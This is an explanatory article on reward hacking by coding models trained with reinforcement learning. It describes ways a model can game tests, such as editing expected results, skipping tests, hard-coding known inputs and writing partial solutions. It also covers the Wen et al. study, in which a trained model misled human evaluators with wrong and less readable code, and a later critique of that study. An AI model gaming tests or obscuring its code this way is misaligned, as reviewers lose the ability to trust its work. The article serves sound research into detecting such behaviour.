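# Unit-test hacking and hard-to-review code in coding models trained by reinforcement learning

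## How can code pass its tests and still be wrong or hard to check?

A coding model is a language model that writes computer programs. Developers train many of them partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes a program, some procedure gives it a score (the reward), and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make programs like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers want code that is correct and preferably readable by others, but both properties are hard to measure at the scale of training. They instead reward something easier to measure, usually passing a set of tests or winning a human judge's approval. A wrong program can do both, so training on these rewards can make a model better at writing wrong programs that pass tests or win approval.

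### What tests and reviewers can establish

A unit test runs a small piece of code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Google, in its handbook on software engineering, reserves the term for tests of narrow scope, such as those of a single class or method. Unit tests are quick to write and quick to run, and programmers lean on them heavily. Take a function that should report whether a year is a leap year in the Gregorian calendar:

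```python
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0
```

A leap-year function might return "true" whenever `year % 4`, the remainder after division by 4, is 0. It passes if a programmer tests only 2024, which is a leap year, and 2023, which is not. But it also returns "true" for 1900, which is wrong because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. The function is right for every year from 1901 to 2099 and wrong for only three years in the calendar's full 400-year cycle. Testing two years picked at random from the cycle would expose the bug with probability 1 − (397/400)², or about 1.5%, and a hundred random picks would still miss it 47% of the time. A programmer who already knows the century rule would find the bug at once.

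The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970), gave the classic argument for why more testing does not close this gap. His university had a machine with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers. There are 2⁵⁴ possible pairs, and at tens of microseconds each, trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. Testing can therefore reveal bugs in such a device but cannot show that it has none. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that when a function has few possible inputs, trying them all is a proof. `is_leap` nearly qualifies, since both the function and the calendar rule repeat every 400 years, so 400 tests would cover every year. But a tester can know that the function repeats only by reading it. Dijkstra likewise concluded from the multiplier that no one can establish correctness while treating the mechanism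 as a black box, and that how far anyone can establish it depends on the program's internal structure.

Real test suites are much less representative of possible inputs than even a random sample would be. Google's *Larger Testing* observes that programmers write most unit-test data by hand, so the data covers a narrow range of cases and tends to reflect its author's biases.

For this reason, many organisations also use code review, in which someone other than the author examines a change, usually before it enters the shared codebase. At Google, an engineer who approves a change vouches that the code does what it says and that it is understandable. The company gives more weight to understandability, because people will read the code many more times than they write it. The owner of that part of the codebase may also ask whether the team can maintain the change. Microsoft's *Reviewer Guidance*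 tells reviewers to read every changed line and to check the logic, the readability of the design and the tests themselves. A reviewer can catch the century bug by thinking of 1900 as an input or by reading the line and noticing that a condition is missing, though the second way works only if the code is clear enough to read.

### Rewards from people and rewards from tests

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's judgments of a model's outputs, train a second model, the reward model, to imitate those judgments, and then optimise the original model against the reward model. The last step usually uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO). In each round, the model writes a batch of answers, the reward model scores them, and PPO raises the probability of answers that scored better than expected and lowers that of the rest. PPO also clips each update so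 that one batch cannot change the model very much. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) explains that this clipping stabilises training when rewards are sparse and erratic.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) keeps this loop but replaces the judgments with an automatic check. For code the check is normally a test run. In the form that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives, training maximises

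$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{verify}(y, y^*)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here *y* is the model's answer, and *y\** is the reference the verifier checks it against (for code, in effect, the expected test results). The second term, with strength β, penalizes the model for drifting away from what it was before training. The method is attractive because it has no learned reward model to fool. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, the model can then fail only by finding answers that pass verification without being correct, but for code that is a large exception. The formula also doesn't depend on whether a person can read the program. Masud and colleagues list readability among the goals that designers struggle to express as a single reward.

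*Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) states formally that passing the public tests is necessary for correctness but not sufficient, so a failure is much better evidence that code is wrong than a pass is that it is right. Failures can also mislead if the test is bad. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen Team, which develops Alibaba's Qwen models, describes a training task whose test required a typo in an output message, so correct code failed. Another task asked for a fix to an import error in a physics library, but its tests checked unrelated plasma calculations.

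Wrong programs often pass the tests in the data that developers use for training. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) reports an audit of 17,861 tasks drawn from real software projects. On 5,351 of them, nearly a third, a plausible but wrong patch (a change to existing code) earned the full reward. Programmers usually write a project's tests with the fix already in hand, to make sure that the old bug does not return rather than to reject every other wrong fix. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real repair tasks. When they strengthened its tests in *SWE-ABS*, about one in five of the patches that had counted as solutions failed.

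Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, explains why errors from a weak test suite need not average out over a long training run the way random noise does. If the verifier made random mistakes, a wrong program might be rewarded on one attempt and not on the next. A weak test suite that passes a wrong program rewards it every time, so training can keep reinforcing the same mistake.

### Correctness, the human verdict and the training reward

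*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), the central study in the debate about misleading code, distinguishes three quantities that people easily confuse when they say a model has "improved".

- **True correctness**, written *R\**, is what the developers actually want. Establishing it typically takes experts without a time limit, which is too expensive for routine use.
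- **The human verdict**, *R*<sup>human</sup>, is the judgment of an individual evaluator with limited time. Such evaluators take shortcuts and overlook subtle errors.
- **The training reward**, *R*<sup>train</sup>, is a cheap automatic stand-in for the human verdict, needed because no one can put a person inside the training loop for every answer. In RLHF it is usually the reward model. For their programming experiment, Wen and colleagues instead gave a reward of 1 to any program that passed the two easiest tests of a problem, in imitation of evaluators who try a few simple inputs.

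A hypothetical example shows how training reward can rise while correctness stays the same. Suppose a model writes 100 programs, of which 40 are correct, and 15 of the 60 wrong ones pass two easy tests. The average training reward is 0.55. After training, 40 programs are still correct, but 45 of the wrong ones pass, so the average reward is 0.85. An evaluator who approves any program that works on a few easy inputs will now approve roughly 85 programs instead of 55. The false positive rate, meaning the share of wrong programs that the evaluator judges correct, rises from 25% to 75%.

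Training can reinforce wrong programs that pass the tests because they receive the same reward as correct ones. On problems the model can solve, training may well make more of its programs correct. On a hard problem, though, a wrong program that passes is often easier to find than a correct one. If none of the model's attempts is correct, wrong programs that pass are the only ones that receive any reward, so the algorithm can reinforce nothing else.

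A model that games its training reward will not necessarily fool human evaluators. It never sees the evaluators' own tests, so what it learns must also work on inputs that other people choose later. Earlier examples of gamed rewards often failed to fool people. Wen and colleagues mention a summarising model that scored well on an automatic measure of word overlap but produced barely readable summaries, which a person could simply reject. The danger is greater when the training reward and the human evaluator miss the same errors. Training can then make a model better at convincing evaluators that wrong answers are right, which Wen and colleagues call "U-Sophistry". The "U" stands for "unintended" because the developers never intended this effect, and the term applies whether or not the model aims to deceive.

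### Reward hacking and three ways to hack a test

U-Sophistry is a special case of reward hacking, which *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) defines as optimising a reward signal at the expense of what its designer intended. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) gives a stricter criterion, that average reward rises while performance on the intended task declines. (In the invented example performance only stays flat, which is enough to mislead an evaluator.) The paper also proves, within its model of training, that even the complete record of an RLVR run does not help detect wrong answers that the verifier accepted, so developers need some separate check of correctness, such as an audit of a sample of answers.

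Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning amplifies a model's hacks or the model brings them along from before that training. *Wrong the Same Way* (Zhang, 2026) found support for the second view in small models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. The share of programs that were rewarded but wrong did not grow over 400 training steps, and the models already wrote the same wrong programs before training. The study was careful, but it covered only short tasks and brief training, and Zhang claims nothing beyond them. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse et al., 2026) suggests that reinforcement learning does amplify hacking. On logic puzzles that call for a general rule, models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), including GPT-5, listed the answers case by case, while models without that training did not.

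Hacking a test can mean quite different things in practice, and the leap-year function will serve for all of them.

**Tampering with the tests.** The model leaves `is_leap` as it is and changes the expected answer for 1900 to "true", or marks that test as one to skip. *The Verification Horizon* also counts changes to the test setup, such as the settings that determine which tests run. Because tampering leaves traces outside the solution, a program that watches the test files for edits will find most of it. But not every edit is an attempt to cheat. Gabor and colleagues saw Google's Gemini delete a test file after solving the problem correctly, apparently to tidy up.

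**Special-casing known inputs.** The model adds a line that returns "false" if the year is 1900. All three tests now pass, but the function is still wrong for 1800 and 2100. A cruder version reads the expected answers from the test file. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) includes programs that only reproduce a worked example from the problem statement. An arbitrary-looking constant in the code is a sign of special-casing. Hidden tests, which the model can neither see nor run, are also good at catching it. When Gabor and colleagues held back up to 30% of each problem's tests, no program with hard-coded answers passed all of them on any problem with a well-defined answer.

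**A model may write a partial solution that fits the inputs people tend to try.** One example is the leap-year check `year % 4 == 0`. A more elaborate case from Gabor and colleagues is a program that solves small inputs by brute force and returns a fixed value for all large ones. Researchers disagree about whether this is hacking. Gabor and colleagues class such programs as misaligned behaviour but not as blatant reward hacking, since they may be a best effort at a problem the model could not solve. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* leaves them out of its count when they show no sign of being built around the tests. *The Verification Horizon* distinguishes wrong programs that pass a weak test suite from active exploitation by the model. The distinction affects what one concludes about the model, but it matters much less to the person deciding whether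 to accept the code, because the bug is the same either way.

Partial solutions are also the hardest of these for a reviewer to spot, because the test files are untouched and the code contains no suspicious constant. The rewarded wrong programs in Zhang's study read as honest attempts, and an audit of all 2,821 of them from one model found that nearly half contained real bugs rather than failing the stricter tests because of a quirk in those tests. Hidden tests are also less likely to catch partial solutions, because they often come from the same source as the visible tests and share their gaps. In three cases, Gabor and colleagues saw Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 pass both sets with a program that did not solve the general problem. The reviewer has to think of an input that breaks the program or follow its logic closely enough to see what is missing. That takes a few seconds for a one-line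 function, but in a long function full of nested loops and conditions (the sort of code that gets high scores on complexity measures), many reviewers will give up on the logic and try a few inputs instead. A partial solution already handles most of the inputs they are likely to choose.

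## What happened when a model was trained on the tests a reviewer would write?

In 2024, Wen and colleagues trained a coding model to pass the kind of tests that a hurried reviewer would try, and then paid programmers to judge its programs. The programmers approved many more of the programs after the training, although hardly any more were correct. The model, DeepSeek-Coder-7B, is far weaker than the coding models of 2026, so the results don't show how often a current model fools people. But they are direct evidence on whether a habit learned from an automatic reward also misleads people who choose their own tests.

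### A reward built from reviewers' habits

The exercises came from APPS, a benchmark of 10,000 programming problems. According to *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* (2021), which introduced the benchmark, the problems come from sites such as Codeforces and Kattis and range from introductory exercises to collegiate competition. Wen and colleagues had an average of 34 tests per problem and counted a program as correct if it passed all of them. The APPS paper gives an average of 21.2 for the benchmark's test half, so Wen and colleagues presumably used a subset of the problems.

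That standard is good but not perfect. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) warns that APPS lets many wrong programs through. Although its average number of tests per problem is high, some problems have far fewer, and some tests check nearly the same thing. The AlphaCode researchers cut the rate of such false passes from 62% to 4% in their own dataset by generating extra tests. So some of the programs that Wen and colleagues counted as correct were probably wrong, and an evaluator who rejected one of them would have been marked as mistaken. The programs they counted as wrong are less doubtful, since each failed at least one test, and their most important number concerns only those programs.

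Wen and colleagues produced the initial model by training it to imitate human-written solutions to 2,148 problems. They then optimised it with PPO on 2,165 problems to produce the trained model. No dataset of human verdicts on programs was large enough to train a reward model, so they ran a pilot study to see how people check code. The evaluators relied heavily on their own tests, averaging 2.4 per program, and used simple inputs, avoiding things like very large numbers.

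The simple-test reward imitates this behaviour by requiring a program to pass only a problem's two easiest tests. The researchers ranked the tests by how many sample programs from the initial model passed each one. Suppose 70 of 100 samples pass one test, 60 pass another, and only 15 pass a test with a very long input. The reward then depends only on the first two tests. On a hard problem, where most of the samples are wrong, this ranking roughly picks out the tests that wrong programs are most likely to pass.

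The reward matched human verdicts about as well as could be expected, given that the evaluators disagreed with each other fairly often. Its correlation with their verdicts was 0.59, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The correlation between one evaluator and another was only slightly higher, at 0.63. True correctness had a correlation of just 0.49 with the verdicts, so running the two easiest tests predicted an evaluator's approval better than knowing whether the program worked. The study used the reward only for training and took its main results from human evaluators.

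### Ten evaluators with ten minutes per program

Wen and colleagues hired 20 evaluators, mostly students of computer science or electronic engineering, and had each of them judge ten practice programs. They dropped people whose answers read like ChatGPT's, and people who carelessly wrote a test in the wrong input format and then concluded that the program was wrong. The ten who remained all had experience with Python, and some had taken part in programming competitions. The interface blocked copying so that no one could paste the code into a chatbot.

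An evaluator had ten minutes to read the problem and the code, run the program on any inputs they liked, and rate the chance that it was correct as 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. A rating above 50% counted as approval. Evaluators did not know which model had written a program. No one judged the same problem twice, because having already worked through it would have made the second program easier to judge.

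Pay depended on both the verdict and the stated confidence. A correct verdict earned $9 at full confidence and $4 at 75%, while a wrong one earned $1 at full confidence and $2 at 75%. Declaring oneself unsure earned $2. This scheme gave people a reason to overstate their confidence. Someone who thought a program equally likely to be right or wrong would make $5 on average by claiming certainty, $3 by claiming 75%, and $2 by admitting to being unsure. Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage noncommittal answers, and they warn against reading the confidence levels as probabilities. The approvals and rejections are more trustworthy, since correct verdicts of either kind paid the same at a given confidence level.

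They sampled 250 problems and collected verdicts on both models' programs for each. On 200 of the problems, the two models were either both right or both wrong, in balanced numbers. On the other 50, only one model was right. A random sample would contain a different mix, so they reweighted the verdicts to estimate the overall rates. If the 200 problems were split evenly, both models were wrong on about 100 of them, which is a modest number for comparing wrong programs.

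The evaluators were competent students solving self-contained puzzles under a time limit. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare evaluators of different ability. A professional reviewing changes to a codebase they know well is in a rather different position from these students.

### More approval, hardly any more correct programs

Evaluators approved the trained model's programs 14.3 percentage points more often than the initial model's, while correctness barely rose. A developer who measured progress by human approval would have concluded that the training had worked. The evaluators' error rate, the share of programs they judged wrongly, rose from 31.3% to 45.7%, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

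Approval rose by 14.3 points and error by 14.4, while correctness was almost unchanged. Error rises when evaluators approve another wrong program and falls when they approve another correct one, so nearly all of the net increase in approval went to wrong programs. If the evaluators had become more generous in general, they would have approved more of the correct programs too.

The false positive rate rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. Wen and colleagues calculated it only on problems that both models got wrong. Without this restriction, a model that fixed just its most blatant failures would leave a more convincing set of wrong programs behind, and the rate would rise even if no single failure had become harder to spot. (The printed formulas for the error rate and the false positive rate contain *R*<sup>train</sup>, the training reward, where *R*<sup>human</sup>, the human verdict, belongs. The definitions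 in words make the intended meaning clear.)

A rise of 18 points on about 100 problems is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain. If the verdicts are independent, a rough 95% interval is 5 to 32 points.

The evaluators put at least as much effort into the trained model's programs as into the initial model's. They spent an average of 558 seconds on each program from the trained model and 540 on each from the initial model, and they wrote slightly more tests for the trained model's programs, with more varied inputs. Both averages are close to the 600-second limit, so more time might well have helped them.

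Nine of the ten evaluators made more errors on the trained model's programs, so the result was not produced by a few gullible people. A paired t-test, which compares each evaluator's error rate on the two models, gave p = 0.049, just under the conventional threshold of 0.05. Ten people is a small sample for this test, which also loses power when the increases differ a lot in size. The result looks somewhat stronger if only the direction of each change is counted. If increases and decreases were equally likely, at least nine of ten evaluators would change in the same direction about 2% of the time.

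Evaluators gave most of the additional approvals of wrong programs at 75% confidence rather than 100%. Wen and colleagues suspect that the evaluators knew the problems were hard and hesitated to fully vouch for any program. The hesitation was probably genuine, since claiming certainty paid better. In the other half of the study, on questions about long reading passages, the evaluators reached wrong verdicts at full confidence more often, and the false positive rate rose by about 24 points.

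To test whether the simple-test reward was the cause, they also trained a model on the full-test reward, which pays only for a program that passes every test, and collected verdicts on 160 of the 250 problems. Correctness rose this time, so their training code could improve a model. Approval and the false positive rate rose much less than under the simple-test reward, and the evaluators' confidence in a program matched its correctness better. One would expect this if the misleading programs came from the gap between the reward and correctness, since a program that works only on small inputs earns nothing under the full-test reward.

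The control has weaknesses besides its smaller sample. A stricter reward is given less often, so the model may have changed less during training, and a smaller change in the code could by itself lead to a smaller change in the verdicts. The control also does not show how much other features of the training contributed, and Chandna, Fluri and Carroll attribute a significant part of the study's findings to bugs in the set-up in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*

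Later work supports part of the control's result. *Klear-CodeTest* (2025) trained the small model Qwen3-4B on either each problem's public tests or a fuller, generated set. The fuller tests led to more sustained improvement on medium and hard problems but made little difference on easy ones, most of which the model could already solve. No human judged the programs. The study also selected the training problems separately for the two versions, which may account for some of the difference.

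*Language Model Learns to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, offers the trained model from the human study for public download. A detector that used the model's internal activations did little better than guessing at identifying its wrong programs, but the evaluators' tests and written explanations show a good deal about how they came to accept those programs.

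### Passing tests that the evaluators made up

The initial model's wrong programs typically failed the first test that an evaluator wrote, but the trained model's wrong programs could pass all of an evaluator's tests (three to five in the cases Wen and colleagues describe). The evaluators wrote these tests after the training was over.

A model that can see the tests may get a high score in a much cruder way. In *The Weakest Link* (2026), a very small model trained with the tests in its prompt learned to copy them into its programs and reached a pass rate of 92.0%. Anyone who read such a program would notice the copying, and it would not help on inputs an evaluator wrote later.

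In one APPS problem, the program reads a line of letters, underscores and parentheses and must print the length of the longest word outside the parentheses and the number of words inside them. The initial model's program reads the wrong line of the input, so it failed the evaluator's first test and fails every test in the benchmark. The trained model's program passed four of the evaluator's tests, and the evaluator was certain it was correct, but it passes only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. It handles `Hello_(x)_` correctly, but on `Hello_(x_y)_` it finds one word inside the parentheses instead of two, because it adds to its count only when it reaches a parenthesis and so misses a word that ends with an underscore.

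In another problem, a set of winter tyres lasts a limited number of days. The trained model's program counts the days below zero, divides by the number of days a set lasts, and rounds up, without considering how those days are spread over the winter. It passed three evaluator tests, including one that the initial model's program had failed, but only 44.7% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 34.2% for the initial model's program.

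On both problems, the trained model's program was more convincing than the initial model's and also somewhat better. Real improvements that fell short of a solution therefore helped fool the evaluators. The examples are hand-picked, so they can't show how common each kind of failure was.

### What three passed tests are worth

How much a passed test should reassure a reviewer depends on how often wrong programs pass it too. For an illustrative calculation with invented numbers, suppose that 40% of a model's programs are correct and that correct programs pass every test. Wrong programs pass each test with probability *s*, independently of the other tests. *B4* (2024), which studies how to choose among many generated programs when the tests may also be wrong, makes a similar independence assumption. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that a program is correct once it has passed *n* tests:

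$$P(\text{correct} \mid n \text{ passed}) = \frac{0.4}{0.4 + 0.6\,s^{n}}$$

If wrong programs pass each test half the time, passing three tests raises the chance that a program is correct from 40% to 84%. If training raises their pass rate to 90%, passing three tests raises that chance only to 48%.

| Tests passed | Chance of correctness if wrong programs pass each test 50% of the time | Chance of correctness if wrong programs pass each test 90% of the time |
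|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 57% | 43% |
| 3 | 84% | 48% |
| 5 | 96% | 53% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 66% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 85% |

After a model was trained on the tests a reviewer would write, a reviewer would need 20 passed tests to get the assurance that three gave before. The evaluators in the pilot wrote an average of 2.4 tests.

Passing tests can be strong evidence that a program is correct when the model that wrote it wasn't trained to pass them. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced OpenAI's early coding model Codex, researchers generated 1,000 programs for each APPS problem and took the first one that passed three public tests. That program was correct more often than a batch of 100 unfiltered programs included a correct one.

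Assuming independence overstates how much the reviewer learns from several tests. One person's tests tend to resemble each other, so a wrong program that passes one will probably pass the next. In the extreme case, 90% of wrong programs pass every simple test and the other 10% pass none. Once a program passes one simple test, its chance of being correct is 43%, and passing more of them doesn't raise it. The reviewer would have to try a different kind of input to learn any more.

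The calculation also assumes that the tests are correct. An evaluator may get the expected output wrong, often because they have not solved the problem themselves. *CVeDRL* (2026), a paper on automatically generated tests, derives how reliable a test must be to be useful. Passing a test raises the chance that a program is correct only if the probability that the test is valid exceeds 1/(1 + *c*), where *c* is the average coverage, roughly the chance that a test reaches a faulty part of the program. If tests reach the fault only 10% of the time, more than about 91% of them must be valid for a pass to be evidence that the program is correct.

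Real evaluators also read the code, and their verdicts lost less reliability than the tests do in this calculation. Suppose again that 40% of programs are correct, and that evaluators approve 65% of the correct ones both before and after training. With the false positive rates from Wen and colleagues, 59% of approved programs would be correct before training and 47% after.

### Code that the evaluators gave up reading

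The trained model's code was also harder to follow. Its wrong programs had fewer helper functions and higher cyclomatic complexity (roughly, more branches and loops) than the initial model's. Wen and colleagues report that evaluators who couldn't understand a program tested it instead, and the model had learned to pass simple tests.

In one case, an array contains only 1s and −1s. For each query, the program must decide whether the array can be rearranged so that a given stretch of it sums to zero. The initial model's program does this in a short helper function called `check`, which wrongly looks at only the two ends of the stretch. Evaluators could easily find the mistake because the decision is made in one small, named function.

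The trained model's program has no helper function. It sorts the queries, keeps a running sum, and processes the queries in nested loops. It also updates a counter that it never uses. The evaluators put more effort into writing tests for this program, and it passed them all. But it passes only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the initial model's program.

Tracing the code by hand reveals a bug that a tiny test would have caught. The program prints 0, meaning "no", for every query that reaches the end of the array. Given the array 1, −1 and a query about both elements, it prints 0, but the correct answer is 1 because the elements add up to zero. The model had therefore not learned to handle all simple inputs. The bug comes from mixing the positions in the queries, which start at 1, with those in the loop, which start at 0, and this makes it hard to spot by reading. The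 evaluators' tests must have missed the bug, or the evaluators did not recognise the wrong answer.

Another problem is to decide whether two separate parallel lines can pass through all of a set of points. The initial model's program was clear enough that evaluators noticed a missing condition without running it. They struggled to follow the nested conditions in the trained model's program and wrote three tests. It passed all three, but it passes only 32.6% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.1% for the initial model's program. A reader could have caught one of its mistakes, near the top, without tracing the code. The program prints "Yes" whenever there are exactly three points, which is wrong if they lie on a straight line.

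The cases suggest that unreadable code and success on simple tests make each other more dangerous, but the experiment cannot show how much each contributes to the 18-point rise in the false positive rate. Separating their effects would require pairs of programs that behave identically and differ only in readability. It is also unclear why the code became messier, since the simple-test reward did not include readability.

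### Fewer of the mistakes that reviewers look for first

Evaluators often began by scanning a program for code that might fail on an unusual input, for instance by looking up an item past the end of a list. The trained model made fewer of these errors. In one problem, a bone moves around a table as a magician swaps cups, and it falls if it reaches a hole. Evaluators quickly rejected the initial model's program because one line could read past the end of a list. The trained model's program has no such line, and it passed two evaluator tests. But it checks for a hole only after each swap, so it misses a hole at the bone's starting position.

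The cinema-ticket problem is a more complicated example. Everyone in a queue holds a single note of 25, 50 or 100 roubles, a ticket costs 25, and the clerk starts with no change. The program must decide whether the clerk can serve the whole queue in order. The initial model's program compares each person's note with the notes of the people just in front, and evaluators saw that this would fail at the head of the queue, where nobody is in front.

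The program treats the last person in the queue as standing in front of the first, because a negative index in Python counts from the end of a sequence (*2.1.5 Sequence Types*, Python documentation). Wen and colleagues describe the fault as an out-of-bounds error, but such an error would crash the program, and this one doesn't. The evaluators' reason for rejecting the program was slightly wrong, but they were right to reject it, because it prints "YES" for a queue of 50 and then 25, although the clerk has no change for the first customer.

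The trained model's program checks that the first person has a 25-rouble note and then keeps a running count of such notes. The start looks sensible, but when someone pays with a 100-rouble note, the program takes only one 25-rouble note out of the till, although the change is 75 roubles. The program passed five evaluator tests that missed this bug. A queue of 25 and then 100 would have exposed it, because the program prints "YES" although the clerk has only one 25-rouble note to give as change.

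The reward can explain why crashes and misread inputs became rarer, because a program with either error usually fails even the simplest tests and earns nothing. Training on those tests therefore tends to remove these errors, but not errors that simple tests do not reach. Evaluators had recognised wrong programs partly by their crashes and misread inputs. A reviewer can reasonably take careful handling of edge cases as a sign that a human programmer understands the problem. It is weaker evidence in code from a model trained this way, because the model can learn to avoid obvious errors without learning to solve the problem.

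## Why did the code become harder to read, and did the experiment's set-up cause it?

In the APPS experiment, neither humans nor models trained to imitate human preferences read the programs during training. The simple-test reward depended only on what a program printed, so two programs with the same output for every input earned the same reward, even if one was neatly divided into named functions and the other was a tangle of loops. A reward for confusing reviewers therefore did not make the code harder to read.

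The loss of readability was therefore a side effect. Some possible causes would exist in almost any training that rewards passing tests. Others come from settings the researchers chose to save memory, and might disappear on a larger computer.

It is also a little unclear how much readability changed. Wen and colleagues counted helper functions and measured cyclomatic complexity only in wrong programs, so their figures don't cover correct ones. The two measures also overlap. Suppose a program has a main function with three decisions and a helper function with two. Their complexities are 4 and 3, for an average of 3.5. Moving the helper's code into the main function leaves one function with five decisions and a complexity of 6, although the program does the same thing. If a tool averages complexity over functions, having fewer helper functions can by itself raise the average, so the two findings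 may partly reflect the same change.

### What could have made the code messier

Extra branches may have made the code harder to read. A model with a wrong general method can sometimes earn the reward by treating an easy case separately. The program that printed "Yes" whenever there were exactly three points has such a branch. Removing code that does nothing also doesn't increase the reward. If special-case branches were the main cause, complexity should have risen most in wrong programs that pass the two easiest tests.

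Training may not have taught the model to write these branches. Zhang checked this in small models on 11 tasks where errors persisted. On nine of them, the untrained models' programs that passed the tests but were wrong gave the typical wrong output at least as often as the trained models' did. The initial model in the APPS experiment may also have written some messy programs that passed easy tests, and training may only have made them more common.

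The code may also have become harder to read because the model lost a style it had learned from examples. The initial model had learned from human-written solutions, and models pick up style from such examples. In *RepoST* (2025), a model trained on solutions by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 began to write more comments, apparently because those solutions had more comments than human-written code. Once training on tests begins, the model is no longer rewarded for resembling the examples, so its style can drift. Drift has no particular direction, so it could explain why the style became less consistent, but a steady loss of helper functions needs another cause.

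The output limit could supply that push. In Chandna and colleagues' experiment, the model could write at most 384 tokens during training. A token is a short piece of text, such as a word or a bracket, so the limit allows perhaps 30 to 40 lines of Python. A program cut off at the limit usually fails its tests. Defining a helper function, returning a value from it and calling it takes roughly 20 tokens, or 5% of the limit. A helper called from several places can save tokens, but one called only once uses tokens that the rest of the program may need.

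Models trained by reinforcement learning do adapt to such limits. In *CodeReasoner* (2025), about 35% of a model's responses hit the length limit at the start of training and only 5% at the end, as the responses became shorter. Much of the text in those responses was repetitive reasoning, which was easier to shorten without harm than code. The output limit also doesn't readily explain the additional branches, since branches also use tokens.

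The last possible explanation is that the training code also cut each problem statement off at 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the model may have written more complex programs to cover cases that the missing text might have mentioned. This seems the weakest of the explanations. In problems like the cinema-ticket one, the story comes before the input and output formats, so a cut may remove what the model needs to pass any test. If every attempt at a problem gets no reward, the reward does not favor complex programs over simple ones.

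These causes may well have acted together, but they make different predictions:

| Possible cause | Effect of a much higher output limit | Effect of switching to the full-test reward | Where readability should fall most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branches for easy inputs | Little change | Weaker, since easy inputs alone earn nothing | Wrong programs that pass the two easiest tests |
| Loss of the style of the examples | Little change | Little change | Everywhere |
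| Output limit | Problem disappears | Little change | Problems with long solutions |
| Missing problem text | Little change | Little change | Problems with long statements |

Wen and colleagues did not report how readable their full-test control's code was, but they may already have the programs needed to check the full-test column. If that code became just as hard to read, the simple-test reward probably did not cause the problem.

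### A reward model could favour unreadable code directly

Things would be different if the reward came from a model trained on reviewers' verdicts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reviewers approve 80% of correct programs when the code is clear and 65% when it is tangled. They approve 30% of wrong programs when the code is clear and 50% when it is tangled, because they miss more of the bugs. If a reward model imitates these verdicts perfectly and a program has probability *p* of being correct, the expected rewards are

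$$\text{clear: } 0.8p + 0.3(1-p) \qquad\qquad \text{tangled: } 0.65p + 0.5(1-p)$$

Tangled code gets more reward whenever *p* is below 4/7, or about 57%. Training would then favour clear code on problems the model usually solves and tangled code on problems it usually gets wrong, where reviewers most need clarity. If reviewers rejected all code they could not follow, training would instead favour clear code on every problem.

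The APPS experiment could not test this, because it had no such reward model. The nearest substitute is a language model acting as judge, and its verdicts may depend little on the form of the code. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (Fetanat, 2026) examined a small model trained on the verdicts of a larger one, which read each program without running it. When Fetanat later generated new answers from the trained model, about two thirds were not valid Python, for unknown reasons. The judge approved 61% of these invalid answers, compared with 83% of the valid ones. A judge that approves code with syntax errors, such as an unmatched bracket, is unlikely to penalise a missing helper function.

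Wen and colleagues did use learned reward models in the question-answering half of their study, which is also where the critics found the most serious faults.

### What the critics found in the training code

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to extend the study rather than refute it. They became suspicious when the models they trained with the original code answered with the same letter about 98% of the time. The initial model that Wen and colleagues had supplied already answered "B" 88.5% of the time. Chandna and colleagues published their findings on the forum LessWrong on 1 December 2025 and presented them at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026.

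In the question-answering task, the model gets a story of about 5,000 tokens, a question and two possible answers, and must choose one answer and argue for it. Chandna and colleagues found that the reward model received the question, the answers and the argument, but not the story. It could reward an argument for sounding plausible but could not check it against the story.

The model being trained received only the first few hundred tokens of the story. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened versions, and it classified about 88% of the shortened ones as having too little information to settle the answer. They conclude that the model had little to learn except how to be persuasive. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because Wen and colleagues report that correctness rose when they rewarded correct answers directly. Some improvement was therefore possible,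 perhaps from the shortened stories that did contain the answer or from cues in the answer options.

Chandna and colleagues then ran a corrected version. They gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can take in much longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. They also rewrote the reward model's prompt. Training on the same kind of reward now raised accuracy from about 49% to 72%, where guessing would give 50%. In the original experiment, accuracy had gone from about 52% to 50%.

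In a further run, the critics kept the new model and the reasoning step but again shortened the stories and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the missing text clearly mattered a lot. But accuracy did not fall as the reward rose, so there was no reward hacking as Chandna and colleagues define it here. Since the hacking disappeared while the text was still missing, the new model or the new prompts must have played a part. Their statement that the original hacking was "entirely due" to the missing text therefore does not follow. Their definition is also narrow, because if the reward rose while accuracy stayed at chance, the arguments were still becoming more convincing without becoming more correct.

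The corrected run covers only one of the two reward models that Wen and colleagues used for question answering, and no people judged its outputs. Each run took about three days on eight A100 GPUs, and the critics had a small academic budget.

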